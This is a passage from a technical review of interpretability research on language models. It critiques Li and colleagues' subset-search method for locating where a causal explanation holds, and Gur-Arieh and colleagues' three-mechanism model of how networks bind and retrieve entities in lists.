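Two later papers, both co-authored by Geiger, are relevant to these problems. Li and colleagues look for subsets of inputs that a classifier can recognise, so that it can assign new inputs to them. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) add up several mechanisms within each input.

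### Predicting where an explanation holds

Li and colleagues start with a single high-level model and a single alignment, and discard any inputs that the network gets wrong. They then run both swaps between every pair of inputs and join two inputs only if both succeed. (The 2025 method gives half credit if only one succeeds.) Next they search for a near-clique, a set in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. This allows a few failed swaps, which would have disqualified a large set in the 2021 clique method. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, keeps adding whichever input leaves the highest share of pairs joined, and returns the largest set it finds. It can then repeat on the remaining inputs. Because every subset uses the same high-level model, the result shows where that explanation works but doesn't show which of several explanations applies.

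The last step is to train a classifier that predicts an input's subset from its features. The classifier provides the missing rule for assigning new inputs to subsets, and it also helps check that the subsets did not arise by chance. If the search had only collected inputs whose swaps happened to succeed, those inputs would have nothing in common, and the classifier would do no better than chance on inputs it had not seen.

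Some of the classifiers use features that the researchers labelled by hand. Others use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises using many features at once, and the resulting features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

A statistical correction could not easily replace a test on new inputs. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) gives confidence intervals for scores such as IIA and warns that they are too optimistic for the highest-scoring of many candidates. One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. This is practical for a dozen candidates, but in one experiment Li and colleagues searched among 512 prompts, which have 2^512 possible subsets. By Asiaee's simplest formula, if a single candidate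 is chosen in advance, it takes about 4,600 random swaps to estimate its IIA to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Correcting for every possible subset raises this to about 450,000 swaps, more than the roughly 262,000 ordered pairs that 512 prompts can form.

### Recovering an algorithm by repeated splitting

The first test continues the experiment in which Li and colleagues deliberately aligned a logic task's final answer with the wrong place in GPT-2 small. Each input contains six symbols, t0 to t5, and the network must evaluate "(A and B) or C". A is true when t2 and t4 differ, B when t0 and t5 differ, and C when t1 and t3 match. The network was right 99.7% of the time.

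The misplaced alignment had an IIA of about 0.78, close to the roughly 0.81 expected from a place that carries only C. After the swap, such a network combines the source's C with the base's "A and B", while the high-level model predicts the source's whole answer. These differ only when the source's C is false (half of pairs) and "A and B" differs between base and source (three eighths of pairs), so the swap should fail for 3 in 16 pairs.

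The inputs split according to whether "A and B" was true, so Li and colleagues made "A and B" a variable and ran DAS again. The new variable aligned almost perfectly with one place in layer 7 and less well with an earlier position in layer 5. They built a graph for the weaker alignment, and the inputs split again. A was false throughout one of the subsets, which separated A from B and completed the algorithm. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

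This is a good demonstration that failed swaps can point to a missing variable. But the researchers had written the formula themselves, and one of their classifiers took the truth values of A, B and C as its features, which made the pieces easier to recognise. The procedure finds inputs that behave alike, but a person still has to work out what they share. The test inputs were new to the classifiers, but they came from the same graph, and the search had already used their swaps to label them.

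### A strong test and a weak one

The second task uses Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt lists ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a particular container. According to the high-level model, the network finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then retrieves the name there. Li and colleagues swapped the whole residual stream at the last word of the prompt in layer 15, rather than a learned subspace of it.

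Both swaps succeeded for only 24% of pairs. The near-clique consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. A rule that accepts exactly the questions about those four statements reached 90% IIA on unseen inputs, and both swaps succeeded for 81% of pairs. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features reached 98% IIA, and both swaps succeeded for 97% of pairs. Li and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that the network's representations indicate which inputs the explanation holds for. That is plausible, but a classifier can also raise IIA by accepting fewer inputs, so the comparison is fair only if the rule and the classifier accept about the same share of inputs.

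Both scores are strong evidence for the positional explanation within the subset. If a swap had no effect, the model would still give the base's answer, which would be correct only when the base and source questions are about the same position. With four equally common positions, the IIA would be 25%.

The third task, finding a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city, has no such protection. Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS to train the subspace so that swapping it would change the language but leave five other attributes, such as continent and time zone, unchanged. Overall IIA was 14.3%, compared with about 98% within the English and Spanish subsets, and both swaps succeeded for about 10% of pairs.

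A subspace with no effect would produce much the same result, since swaps within a language would succeed and swaps between languages would fail. The graph would then split into one cluster per language, and the search would find the largest clusters first. Training encourages such a subspace to some extent, because a swap that does nothing never disturbs the other attributes. The swaps between languages are the informative ones, and most of them failed.

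Li and colleagues instead think that training separated language from the other attributes only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters, and that the subspace is faithful for English and Spanish. However, the same scores could occur even if the subspace weren't faithful for those two languages. The classifier predicted the subsets with 90% accuracy, but this doesn't settle the question, because its features come from the full activations, which probably reveal a city's language whether or not the trained subspace does anything. A classifier can therefore rule out that a subset arose by chance, but not that it consists of easy tests.

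Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from, so they describe it as a structured search rather than automatic interpretation. They mostly tested explanations with a single variable, and expect that large subsets with high IIA may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Three mechanisms on the same input

In the second task, the simple rule leaves out questions about the six middle statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found that position explains the answers poorly there, and looked for what else the network uses.

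Suppose the base prompt says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt says "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism stores the position of the relevant group of words, here the second.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, "Ann", and looks for the group that contains it.
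- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, "pie".

They chose the prompts so that each mechanism leads to a different answer when the source's activations replace the base's:

| Mechanism that decides the answer | What it finds in the base prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
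| None (the swap has no effect) | The group with "Tim" | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because, at each word, these networks can use only that word and the ones before it. In "Tim loves tea", the network therefore cannot store "tea" at the position of "Tim" for a later question about who loves tea. It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "tea".

A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" already retrieved. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to a word missing from the base prompt, such as "cod". When they swapped activations at the last layer before retrieval, the network did not answer "cod", as expected if the activations held a pointer with nothing to point to in the base prompt. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod".

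The experiments swapped the whole residual stream at the last word of prompts that each contained 20 groups. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, position controlled the answer when it pointed to a group near the start or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated position, as though the network encoded position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained much of the rest. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when the answer came last.

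### The formula and its fit

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a causal model in which all three mechanisms contribute to the score Y_i of the candidate answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] · 1(i = i_R)

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. In the example they are 2, 1 and 3. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional term also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P divided by the number of groups, so the curve can be wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. 1(i = i_L) equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for all others, so the lexical term raises only that group's score. Likewise, the reflexive term raises only the score of i_R. The lexical and reflexive terms each have a separate weight for each of the 20 groups. With w_pos and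 the three numbers that set σ, the model has 44 fitted parameters.

With 20 groups, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps and averaged the network's probabilities over the groups. They fitted the parameters on 70% of the 8,000 averages and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. The test data therefore contained combinations that were not used for fitting, a check that the 2025 method lacks. But each position also appeared in the training data, so they did not test the model on new positions or tasks.

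They measured the fit as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. This similarity runs from 0 to 1. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts about musicians, their genres and their instruments. The columns show whether the answer comes first, second or third in its group.

| Causal model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
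| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full model's average of 0.95 and the 0.44 for exact position, which they call the prevailing view. Exact position does worse even than a uniform guess, which averages 0.50, because it puts all its probability on one group and so scores badly whenever the network is unsure. The bell curve alone is a fairer comparison, at between 0.69 and 0.84. The other two mechanisms still add a good deal, though usually not both at once. When the answer comes first or last in its group, removing one of them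 barely lowers the model's score.

There is more evidence for the broader pattern than for the formula. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the swaps on two tasks in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and on all ten of their tasks in two of those models. They saw similar shifts between mechanisms throughout. The 0.95 score comes from one model on one task. They also fitted the formula to a second task and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both tasks, and the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95. For Qwen, the bell curve alone reached 0.77 to 0.87, so the other mechanisms added less.

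The balance also depends on the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the pattern held as the text grew to ten times its length. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position carried almost no information in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The formula has no term for length, so its weights would need refitting.

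### Switching or blending

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that they follow Pîslar and colleagues in combining causal models. In Pîslar and colleagues' 2025 definition, the input selects one model and the variables of the others become null, whereas in the newer model all three variables have values on every input and the output depends on all of them.

A weighted sum can reproduce a switch if its weights may depend freely on the input, because all but one of them can be zero. On any given input, a switch gives the output of only one component model, so it cannot reproduce a sum that describes two weak signals reinforcing each other, or an answer to which the network gives 60% probability. However, a switch makes an exact prediction for each swap within a cell and identifies the algorithm at work. A sum predicts only a distribution, so researchers have to decide how closely the network's behavior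 must match it.

The formula is a plain sum, so it also has no term for two effects that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. The lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the position the positional signal indicated, and weaker when it pointed near the target of the reflexive signal.

The high similarity score doesn't prove that the network blends mechanisms on each input, because the formula was fitted to averages. If the lexical mechanism alone decided 75 of the 150 swaps and the positional mechanism alone decided the other 75, the average would still show two peaks. A test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives better evidence. They changed the source prompt so that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to a word missing from the base prompt, and the network fell back on a noisy positional signal. This suggests that the positional signal is present even on inputs where another mechanism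 would normally decide the answer. A network that used only one mechanism per input could produce the same result only if it had an extra rule for what to do when a pointer fails.

The same question remains open for layer 7 of the addition network. IIA depends only on the network's top answer. Suppose that after a swap of X + Y, the network always splits its probability between the old sum and the predicted one, in proportions that vary slightly from pair to pair. Some swaps would then succeed and others narrowly fail, so the algorithm would sort the inputs into cells even though the network treats them all the same way. The probabilities of the two sums would help distinguish switching from blending. If the network switches, nearly all the probability should go to one sum or the other, whereas a blend should often leave a substantial share on both.
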